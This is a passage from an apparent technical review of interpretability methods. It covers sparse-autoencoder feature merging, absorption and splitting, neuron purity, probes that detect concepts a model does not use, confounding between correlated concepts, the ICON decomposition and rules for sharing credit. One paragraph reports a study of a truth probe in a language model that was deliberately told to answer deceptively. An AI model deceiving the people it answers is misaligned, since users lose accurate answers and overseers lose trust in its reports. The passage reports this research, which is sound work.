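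Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents, but even very large dictionaries seem to miss some. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect merging to be the norm. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then made two copies of each SAE, added 64 features to one copy, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If an old feature had absorbed part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should lose that part. To test for this, they measured how much of the difference between the two copies' old features lay along the new features' directions, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions.

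The score was positive for every dictionary tested, from 128 features to 65,536, and much higher for those with 4,096 or fewer. But the random directions are an easy baseline to beat. New features point in directions along which the activations vary, and two copies of an SAE may diverge mainly along those directions even if no concepts have merged. The score's steep fall as dictionaries grow is therefore better evidence of merging than its staying above zero.

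In one example of what the score detects, the researchers added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

### Absorption

A larger dictionary reduces this merging but makes another failure more likely, which Chanin and co-authors named absorption in 2024. A general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, and a more specific feature activates in its place. For example, an SAE may have a feature that seems to detect US cities but doesn't activate on New York or Detroit, which have features of their own.

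The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the network adds a unit vector **c** for any US city and also adds a perpendicular unit vector **d** for Detroit. With pure features, a mention of Detroit activates both "US city" and "Detroit", for a total weight of 2. If the "Detroit" feature points along **c** + **d** instead, it can reconstruct the activations alone with a weight of 1.41, and "US city" can stay inactive.

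This is hard to notice from the features' outputs. The "Detroit" feature still responds only to Detroit, and since Detroit is always a US city, its output gives no more information than the true "Detroit" label. The "US city" feature is right about most cities. But changing either feature no longer has the effect its name suggests. Removing "US city" has no effect on a sentence about Detroit, and strengthening "Detroit" also strengthens "US city".

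Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. They use nested dictionaries, so the first 128 features, for example, must reconstruct the activations without the rest, and so must the first 512. If a general feature fails to fire where it should, the error of the smaller dictionaries increases. But small dictionaries merge concepts, so the design reduces absorption but increases merging.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance merging against absorption by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. They tested this on artificial data with one general concept and three specific ones, each present in 15% of the general concept's cases. With a weight of 0.25, merging and absorption nearly cancelled out. When the specific concepts were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of cases, no single weight worked for all three. The best one left some merging of the most common concept and some absorption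 of the rarest.

On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each dictionary at about 0.75 times the next larger one gave better results on several benchmarks than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. The exception was a benchmark built on correlated concepts, such as profession and gender. It takes a classifier trained on data in which the two always go together and tests whether removing a few SAE features can correct the classifier's bias. Scores on this benchmark were better with more weight on the inner dictionaries, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

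### Splitting

Splitting is the failure in which several features each detect part of a single concept. Each may be pure, but none is a complete detector, and removing one leaves most of the concept in place.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of features that could change the country Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city without changing attributes such as the city's language or continent. If the change works, the model completes a sentence about Paris with "Japan". Depending on the type of SAE, the search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features from a dictionary of about 65,000. Many of these probably represent particular countries or cities, so the count overstates how finely the SAE has divided the general concept "country". Even so, the result means that no single feature controls which country the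 model assigns to a city.

Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. To handle splitting, they match each concept to a group of features. A greedy search picks the feature that best matches the concept's labels, then the one that best matches the examples not yet covered, and stops when adding another no longer helps. The group counts as active if any of its features is active.

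This rule works if the features cover different cases of a concept, such as striped bellies on different kinds of birds. It can't reassemble their example, because a group that is active for either stripes or a belly would also respond to a striped wing and a plain belly.

### Varying the correlation between known concepts

Measuring how correlation affects SAEs requires text with known concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* uses a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (the subject area, such as news or science). The researchers varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The test sentences had no such correlation.

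They scored the features in two ways. The first is the highest correlation between a concept's label and any single feature, averaged over concepts. A feature that has merged two concepts scores poorly. If a feature responded equally to "red" and "round", its correlation with each label on balanced pictures would be only 0.71. The second measure is DCI disentanglement, where 1 means that each feature helps to predict only one concept. A companion score, completeness, is high if a single feature predicts a concept and low if the prediction depends on many features.

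All the SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most features were sensitive to one concept, but it generally took about 10 features to predict a concept as well as possible. By these measures, splitting was a much bigger problem than merging.

Linear probes, which learn from labels, tracked the concepts better than SAE features up to a correlation of 0.9, though their performance began to decline above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences, were about equally accurate at every correlation. This advantage depends on having suitable pairs, because unpaired sentences don't show which concepts changed.

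### Moving one feature without moving others

These scores suggest that one could steer a concept through its best feature without affecting the others. To check, the researchers set that feature to five times its highest value in training and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the intended concept| / Σ |change in each other concept|

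A score of 1 means that the intended change is as large as all the side effects combined. The average scores were:

| | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The ReLU SAE is the basic kind, while a top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights. The sum in the formula treats each value of a concept separately, so it has seven to nine terms. A selectivity of 0.3 therefore means the average side effect is about 40% as large as the intended effect. Some features did much better than average, so the researchers could change a few concepts with fairly small side effects.

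Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 didn't consistently reduce selectivity, so correlation in the SAE's training data can't be the main cause of the side effects. The correlation affected only one pair of values, while the selectivity scores average over all of them. The model may link the concepts, or the intervention may be too strong. Five times a feature's highest value is far outside its normal range, and an intervention that large could disturb concepts that a smaller one wouldn't.

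The researchers also steered two features at once. The combined effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case (1 would be a perfect match). The features hardly interacted, yet each still changed several concepts, so a lack of interaction between two features is not evidence that either is pure. For example, if strengthening "red" raises redness by 1 and roundness by 0.4, and strengthening "round" raises roundness by 1 and redness by 0.4, then strengthening both raises each property by 1.4, which is exactly the sum even though each feature affects both concepts.

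Even a feature that responds to only one concept may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed single features from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's next-word scores. The changes rarely lay along one shared direction. Features tied to fixed facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects than features involved in operations such as copying an earlier word, but even the effects of the fact features usually spanned several directions. Varied effects make sense for copying, because the right output depends on the word being copied.

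### Testing against human annotations

Generated sentences contain few concepts, and these are clear-cut. Klotz and colleagues instead used human annotations of photographs, along with their pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They treated each feature as on or off and scored its match with a concept by F1, which is high only if the feature is active for most images with the concept and for few without it. A feature that has merged two concepts scores poorly for either concept, because it is also active for images that show only the other. This holds even if the feature responds weakly to one concept and strongly to the other, because any activity counts as "on".

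Larger dictionaries have an unfair advantage here because they have more features that could match a concept by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Many other evaluation measures did not reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

For the edited images, the researchers recorded whether the group of features for the added attribute switched on and whether the group for the removed attribute switched off. Averaged over all pairs, a perfect SAE would score +1 for additions and −1 for removals. A group that relied on a correlated attribute would not change, because the edit leaves that attribute alone. Larger dictionaries responded less reliably to the edits, so the researchers recommend ones of moderate size. But these averages cover only the groups for the edited attributes, so they don't show whether an edit also switched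 on features for something else.

### The purity of single neurons

These failures might seem a reason to return to the network's own neurons, and several studies from 2026 dispute the view that neurons mix too many concepts to be interpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a language model's computations requires no more neurons than SAE features.

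Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", so a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two clean poles. It estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

In 2023, a project started by Cammarata found that only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, were interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate, based on 500 randomly chosen neurons, that about 70% of that model's neurons have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The figures come from different models, and the standard for a readable neuron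 also changed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is a poor detector for either topic, but one word describes its effect on the output. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are spread over neurons much as concepts are split over SAE features.

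Both main results are about unrelated concepts. This leaves out most of the overlap that matters for purity, because concepts that often occur together are usually related. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump whose weaker activations include MAGA hats, and a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. An audit that looks for unrelated concepts counts each of these as a neuron with one main concept and some offshoots. But a hat and a politician are different concepts, and a "Trump" detector that responds to the hat when Trump is absent is using a proxy.

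Cammarata argues that a neuron's two or three meanings should count as a group, because the network treats them as similar. This may well describe the network accurately. Prieto and colleagues' small networks, for example, benefited from giving "December" and "Christmas" similar directions. But the grouping doesn't help someone find out which of two grouped concepts affected an answer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

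*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, acknowledges that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely mixed. Its main argument is that short descriptions of neurons make accurate predictions. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

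Because this test uses random text, a description can pass easily even if the neuron also responds to a correlated concept. Few random passages mention either the Titanic or steam engines, so the description "the Titanic" would do well even if the neuron responded equally to both. A harder test would use passages about steam engines unrelated to the Titanic.

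## How a concept the model does not use can look important

A harder test of a neuron's description would show more precisely what the neuron responds to, but not whether the model uses that response. Even a perfect detector can lead to a false explanation, because a model's activations encode concepts that the model does not use, and these can correlate with ones that it uses.

The usual inference has this form:

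1. A detector can read the concept from the model's activations, or the detector's score tracks the model's output.
2. If so, the model uses the concept.
3. Therefore, the model uses the concept.

An experiment can establish the first premise. The second is false.

### Concepts that are present but unused

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes could find a concept that was useless for a network's task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The networks were trained only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes could still tell past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

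Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors, which already encode tense. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. The control was imperfect because the rule used to identify past-tense sentences matched the probe's tense labels only 89% of the time. In a second experiment, which avoids this weakness, the task was to decide whether two strings start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, even though the "c" was irrelevant to the task.

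*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. The reverse occurred in the middle layers, where replacing the activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

Even if the model uses a concept, a probe can give the most weight to the wrong features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in a language model they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by their alignment with the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both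 lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

The gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Part of the gap also arose because their ranking of features for the probe ignored how active each feature was. Features selected with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of answers. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, but the probe still contained useful information about it.

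A probe may also have learned a proxy for the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The same kind of correlation can make a concept the model does not use appear to affect the output.

### An apparent effect of 0.6

Suppose a model is given the original thousand pictures of fruit and outputs 1 for red fruit and 0 for all other fruit, regardless of shape. Suppose also that the detectors for "red" and "round" are perfect. The fruit figures in the rest of this section are calculated from this example, not measured.

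Of the 500 round fruits, 400 are red, and of the 500 fruits that are not round, 100 are red. The model's average output is therefore 0.8 for round fruits and 0.2 for the rest. Being round appears to raise the output by 0.6, though the model ignores shape.

The apparent effect of "round" disappears when we hold "red" fixed. The output is always 1 for red fruit and always 0 for other fruit, whether or not the fruit is round. This is an example of confounding, since "round" seems to affect the output only because it occurs together with "red". A regression that predicts the output from both labels makes the same adjustment in one step, and gives "red" a coefficient of 1 and "round" a coefficient of 0.

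In confounding, the "round" detector is pure, but we infer the wrong thing from its score. This differs from the problem of entangled concept vectors, in which the "round" vector itself contains some red.

Methods that discover concepts can make the same mistake if they choose concepts for how well they reproduce the model's predictions. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small model that classifies film reviews. The concepts from Concept-Shap reproduced 84% of the model's predictions, but leaving out one concept changed this figure by only 1.3 percentage points on average. With the paper's own method, which rewards concepts whose removal changes the predictions, the average change was 11.1 points.

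They conclude that the older method finds concepts that merely correlate with the output. However, removing a concept would also have little effect if the model used it but another concept on the list carried the same information. They also trained their own method to increase a quantity closely related to the one being compared, which favours it in the comparison.

### The limits of adjusting for other concepts

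Holding "red" fixed works perfectly in the example because the labels are exact and nothing else affects the output. If the output also varies for unrelated reasons, the regression has to estimate the effect of "round" mainly from the pictures in which "red" and "round" differ, and correlation makes these scarce. At a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if the concepts were uncorrelated. An equally precise estimate therefore needs about 1.6 times as many pictures at a correlation of 0.6, and about 13 times as many at 0.96.

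Mistakes in the "red" detector can make "round" look important even though the model ignores shape. If the detector is wrong on a random 10% of pictures and we use its output in place of the true label, the regression gives "red" a coefficient of 0.67 and "round" a coefficient of 0.28.

This happens because "round" now helps to correct the detector. If the detector's output is "not red" but the fruit is round, there is a fair chance that the fruit is red after all. To the regression, the "round" label is simply a second imperfect measurement of redness. The false credit depends on both the detector's accuracy and the correlation:

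| Correlation between "red" and "round" | "Red" detector wrong on 2% | "Red" detector wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

At a correlation of 0.96, "round" differs from "red" on 2% of pictures. A "red" detector with a 2% error rate therefore measures redness no better than the "round" label does, and the regression splits the credit evenly between them. With a 10% error rate, the detector is worse than the label, and most of the credit goes to "round", which the model does not use.

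Researchers in other fields know this problem well. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rose with the temperature. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduced the correlation from 0.49 to 0.33. The false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

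They also showed that larger samples make the false finding more likely. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, but the importance wrongly credited to the concept does not, so the wrong result looks more certain. A larger auditing dataset therefore reduces the instability caused by correlation but not the bias caused by a faulty detector.

Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings were most common when measurements were moderately reliable. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* disputes this pattern, using a derivation that doesn't require both variables to be equally reliable. The fruit calculation agrees with the later result, because making only the "red" detector more accurate always reduces the false credit for "round".

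The bias can also hide a real effect. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* shows that errors in measuring a confounder can push another variable's estimated effect towards zero or away from it. If roundness really lowered the fruit model's output by 0.28, the regression with the 10% error rate would estimate its effect as zero.

Impure detectors cause other errors. Suppose the "red" score is the true label plus 0.2 whenever the fruit is round. This score still ranks every red fruit above every other fruit, but the regression gives "round" a coefficient of −0.2, which cancels the added 0.2. Or suppose the "round" detector copies the true "red" label, while the "red" detector is wrong on 10% of pictures. The regression then gives "round" a coefficient of 1 and "red" a coefficient of 0.

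A balanced set of pictures avoids these problems for "red" and "round" if both detectors make only random mistakes, as the first row of the table shows. But the balancing must use the true labels. If we use the faulty "red" detector to sort the pictures into four equal groups, "round" still appears to raise the output by 0.28.

### Dividing a layer's variance with ICON

Rane and colleagues developed the method in *ICON decomposition* to assess many correlated concepts together. A concept's score is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that it accounts for, given the other concepts and the outcome that the model is meant to predict. The method has four steps:

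1. Rescale all the activations, the concept labels and the outcome to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use partial least squares to find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of labels that have the highest covariance. Subtract what each sum explains from its own data, then look for another pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts the activation sum, and give each concept only the variance that earlier ones left unexplained.
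4. Scale these amounts by how much of the layer's variance the pair covers, and add them up over all pairs. Report the remainder as unexplained.

For the fruit model's output, "red" has the larger weight, so it enters first and explains everything. "Red" therefore scores 1 and "round" scores 0.

To test the method against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated simple images and a pool of 100 candidate concepts. Only 15 of these affected the images, and two of the 15 also affected the outcome. The other 85 could not influence a model's activations, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts per network. They measured error as the fraction of the total credit that a method assigned to the wrong concepts:

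| Layer | ICON | Best of seven baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The baselines were linear probes, two kinds of concept vector and four standard statistical measures. As the correlation of the unused concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to them grew 8 to 12 times. The importance that ICON assigned to them grew by at most a fifth.

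The closest competing method credited each concept with only the variance that no other listed concept could explain. In the second-to-last layer, it needed about 5,000 images to match the error that ICON reached with about 250. Much of ICON's advantage therefore comes from staying stable on small datasets, which matters because few datasets have many concept labels. The comparison with probes and concept vectors is less exact because their scores aren't shares of variance.

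A concept can receive a high share of the credit in an early layer even if the model doesn't use it. In the third-to-last layer of the simulated networks, 72% to 84% of the true credit belonged to concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome. In the final output, their share was 1% to 2%. The researchers therefore recommend following each concept through several layers.

### An artefact in skin images

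In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise skin conditions and inserted a microscope lens artefact into some of the melanoma images. They first audited a clean model, trained without the artefact, on datasets where the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON attributed less than 1% of the credit to the artefact on every dataset. The share attributed by the linear probe rose with the correlation, reaching up to 12%, although the model did not change.

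They got a similar result with a timestamp that appeared in no training set but correlated with the microscope artefact in the auditing data. ICON again gave it less than 1%. One type of concept vector gave it about 9%, and the other gave it 0.5% to 11%, depending on the dataset.

ICON also detected models that had learned the shortcut. As the researchers inserted the artefact into more of the training images, the share of the final output that ICON attributed to the artefact rose from about 0% to 43%. These percentages exclude the variance that ICON couldn't explain, which was at least about 80% in every hidden layer.

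The researchers tested for false alarms at correlations of up to 0.95, but they tested ICON's ability to find a real shortcut on data where the artefact's correlation with melanoma was only 0.30. ICON's list also includes the outcome, so if a shortcut nearly always accompanies the outcome, ICON could attribute the shortcut's effect to the outcome instead. These results are strong evidence that ICON avoids false alarms but weaker evidence that it would find such a shortcut.

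### Two brain-scan models

The researchers also applied ICON to two models whose true reliance on concepts is unknown. The first identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the final output, ICON gave the most credit to sex and, after accounting for sex, almost none to binge drinking. A probe also credited binge drinking and several health-related concepts.

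To check ICON's answer, the researchers retrained the model on people chosen so that sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, slightly better than chance. This supports the conclusion that most of the model's apparent skill came from information about sex.

The second model predicted age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the model's output to true age and less than 1% to the other concepts on the list, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe, however, gave high scores to many concepts, including employment status and sex.

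The researchers took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two checks on them. The first compared the model's error on an ordinary sample of people with its error on a sample chosen so that the concept no longer correlated with age. The second tested whether the prediction still depended on the concept after adjusting for age and the other seven concepts.

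| Concept | ICON score | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
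| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | Not testable | No |

None of the changes in error was significant. Only the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age had a significant remaining dependence, so the three that only the probe ranked highly passed neither check.

This agreement is encouraging but inexact. ICON's second to fifth scores are equal to three decimal places, and blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold for significance (*P* = 0.0065 against a limit of 0.00625). The first check couldn't test employment status, the probe's top concept, because some age groups had no one in some employment categories. The evidence against the probe's long list is stronger than the evidence for ICON's exact ranking.

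### Who gets the shared credit

Two correlated concepts can explain some of the same variation, and the data don't determine which should get credit for it. ICON credits the concept with the larger weight. Rane and colleagues describe this as a convention for reducing false alarms, and other rules divide the credit differently.

Each cell below gives the share for "red" and then the share for "round":

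| | Each concept alone | Partial | Shapley | Proportional | Strongest first (ICON) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses only red, correlation 0.6 | 1 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.18 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Model uses only red, correlation 0.96 | 1 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Model adds red and round equally, correlation 0.6 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 or 0.20 / 0.80 |
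| Model uses only red, correlation 0.96, "red" detector wrong on 10% | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 |

**The partial rule** gives a concept only the variance that no other listed concept can explain, and credits shared variance to none of them. An unused concept gets nothing if the labels are exact, but a concept that the model relies on can also get almost nothing. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) points out that if a model adds two perfectly correlated variables, both score 0.

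**The Shapley rule** adds the concepts in every order and averages what each one contributes, giving every order equal weight. Correlated concepts therefore share credit even if the model ignores one of them. With two concepts and a model that uses only the first, the unused one gets *r*²/2. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) notes that researchers call this "Shapley's joke".

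Equal sharing has a rationale. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, assume that a variable's variation can't change independently of the variables it is correlated with. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) adds that the rule allows for any causal relationship among the variables, including one where a variable has no direct effect on the output. That makes sense for studying a system in the world, where colour might influence shape, but less for finding out what a trained network computes, because the network either uses its representation of shape or doesn't.

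*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) illustrates this choice with a model that multiplies three inputs by 1, 2 and 3. When all three inputs are 1, Shapley values that follow the data's correlations match these multipliers only if the inputs are independent. Otherwise, correlated inputs share the credit.

*Feature Importance* (2023) observes that adding an exact copy of a variable also changes Shapley scores, even though the copy adds no predictive information. If a concept list included "red" under three names, each name would get a third of the credit.

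*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) introduced the **proportional rule**, which gives more of the shared credit to variables that contribute more on their own. With two concepts, it divides the explained variance in proportion to their partial scores. It assumes that a concept should get no credit if it adds nothing to the others. In one of Cho and Joseph's examples, a variable has a coefficient of 0.001 but a correlation of 0.9 with an important variable. The Shapley rule gives it 20% of the credit, and the proportional rule gives it less than a millionth.

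**Strongest first** assumes that the concept most closely tied to the activations is the one the model uses. This works in the first two rows of the table. In the third row, the model uses both concepts equally and their weights are equal, so chance variation in the sample determines which concept gets 0.80 and which gets 0.20. A low ICON score can therefore mean that the model ignores a concept, or that it uses the concept but the credit shared with a slightly stronger one was assigned to the stronger one. When auditing for shortcuts, missing a concept the model uses may be worse than a false alarm.

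ICON's simulation doesn't test this case. It independently samples the concepts that affect the images, so those concepts aren't correlated with each other. Every correlated concept accompanies one that affects the images and is weaker than it, so "strongest first" gives the right answer.

None of the rules works in the last row, because "round" measures redness better there than the faulty "red" detector does. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one variable among several perfectly correlated ones. If a rule still produces an exact share in that case, the share comes from the rule's own assumption.

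### A concept missing from the list

All these rules divide credit only among the listed concepts. If the fruit list contains "round" but not "red", "red" cannot be held fixed, and the apparent effect of 0.6 returns. ICON would attribute 36% of the variance to "round" and report 64% as unexplained, which would be a useful warning that a concept is missing. At a correlation of 0.96, however, "round" would get 92% and only 8% would be unexplained. The warning therefore weakens as the listed concept becomes more strongly correlated with the missing one.

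A large remainder can also arise when the network encodes a listed concept in a non-linear way, because ICON uses linear regressions. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON can't distinguish this from a missing concept. The 22% left unexplained in the brain-age model could come from either.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, make a related criticism of TCAV. A TCAV score indicates whether a concept is related to a prediction, but several weakly related concepts may appear on the list while the most important one is missing. They recommend also measuring completeness:

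completeness = (accuracy using only the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (the model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

A completeness of 1 means the concept scores are enough to match the model's accuracy. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs whether an odd number of its inputs are 1, where each input is 0 or 1 at random. Completeness is 1 when all the inputs are on the list, but it falls to 0 if a single input is missing, because the others predict the output no better than guessing.

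Correlation between concepts can hide the omission of a concept the model uses. Suppose the fruit model's task is to recognise red fruit, and "round" is the only listed concept. If "round" predicts the answer with 80% accuracy, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the correlation between "round" and "red" is 0.96, completeness is also 0.96, even though the model doesn't use "round". A high score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the listed concepts, though a low score does show that the list is inadequate.

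### Removing the influence of context

Some confounders never appear on a list because nobody thought to label them. In a bird photograph, for example, the lighting can affect both the image and the annotator's judgement of the bird's colour. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove such influences without measuring them. They treat a concept label *c* as the sum of a part that depends on the class *y*, a part that depends on an unknown confounder *u*, and random noise:

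*c* = *f*(*y*) + *h*(*u*) + noise

If the confounder and the noise are independent of the class, they average out to the same constant in every class. The average concept label for each class therefore depends only on *f*(*y*), apart from that constant. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. The method has three steps:

1. Predict each concept label from the class alone.
2. Train a network to predict these cleaned labels from the image.
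3. Predict the class from the network's concept predictions.

Bahadori and Heckerman tested this on the bird photographs with 312 attributes. For 112 of them, the image predicted the annotators' labels better than the species did. The largest differences were mostly for colours, which fits the idea that lighting or background affected the annotations. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator marked the back as definitely green, apparently because of reflections. The debiased model gave "green back" a score of 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12.

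The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of images, up from 39.5%. The researchers also removed the concepts that each model ranked as least important and retrained the final part of the network. The debiased model's accuracy held up better relative to its starting point, which suggests that its ranking was better.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of better concepts, because the cleaned labels are computed from the species. Training on them teaches the detectors more about the species, whether or not they recognise the attributes any better. The method also assumes that context is independent of the class, which is doubtful for birds. Seabirds tend to appear against water, and averaging over all photographs of a species wouldn't remove that background's effect.

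The averaging can also make concepts harder to separate. Like species-level labels, it gives every photograph of a species the same concept values. In the fruit data, suppose the only classes are "apple" and "not apple", and apples are more often red and round than other fruit. Each cleaned label then has only two values, one for apples and one for everything else, so the correlation between "red" and "round" rises from 0.6 to 1. Red bananas and green melons can no longer help separate the two concepts.

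## What it means to change one concept when others usually change with it

Statistical adjustment can give the wrong answer when a detector makes mistakes or a concept is missing from the list. An experiment that changes a concept in the input, runs the model again and compares the outputs seems to avoid both problems. But if red fruit is usually round, anyone who changes "red" must also decide whether to change "round".

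### Two effects of one concept

Consider a model that adds 1 to its output if a fruit is red and another 1 if it is round. If we turn a green fruit red and keep its shape, the output rises by 1, which is the fixed-others effect of "red".

We could instead let shape vary with colour as it does in the thousand pictures, where 80% of red fruit is round but only 20% of other fruit is. The average output is then 1.8 for red fruit and 0.2 for the rest, and the difference, 1.6, is the others-follow effect.

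Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The fixed-others effect measures how the model uses redness, which is what someone looking for a shortcut needs to know. The others-follow effect predicts how much higher the output will be for red fruit than for other fruit, as long as colour and shape stay correlated. People make mistakes when they calculate one and report it as the other. For the model that ignored shape, the apparent effect of 0.6 for "round" was the others-follow effect, and the fixed-others effect was 0.

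Concept vectors can cause the same confusion. If a model's output is the sum of the activations' components along **p** and **q**, moving the activations by **p** raises the output by 1, while moving them by **p** + 0.6**q**, the mixed "red" vector from the fruit pictures, raises it by 1.6. The larger figure is the effect of changing red when the other concept changes with it, but people usually read it as the effect of changing red alone.

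The word "follow" refers only to a statistical pattern. Painting a banana red doesn't make it round, so the model's output for that banana would rise by 1, not 1.6.

Even when we change one concept and hold the others fixed, the effect can depend on which fruit we change. Suppose a model outputs 1 only for fruit that is both red and round, and 0 otherwise. Changing the colour to red from another colour then raises the output by 1 for round fruit and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is therefore the share of fruit that is round, which is 0.5 over all the pictures, 0.8 over the red fruit and 0.2 over the other fruit.

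### The causal concept effect

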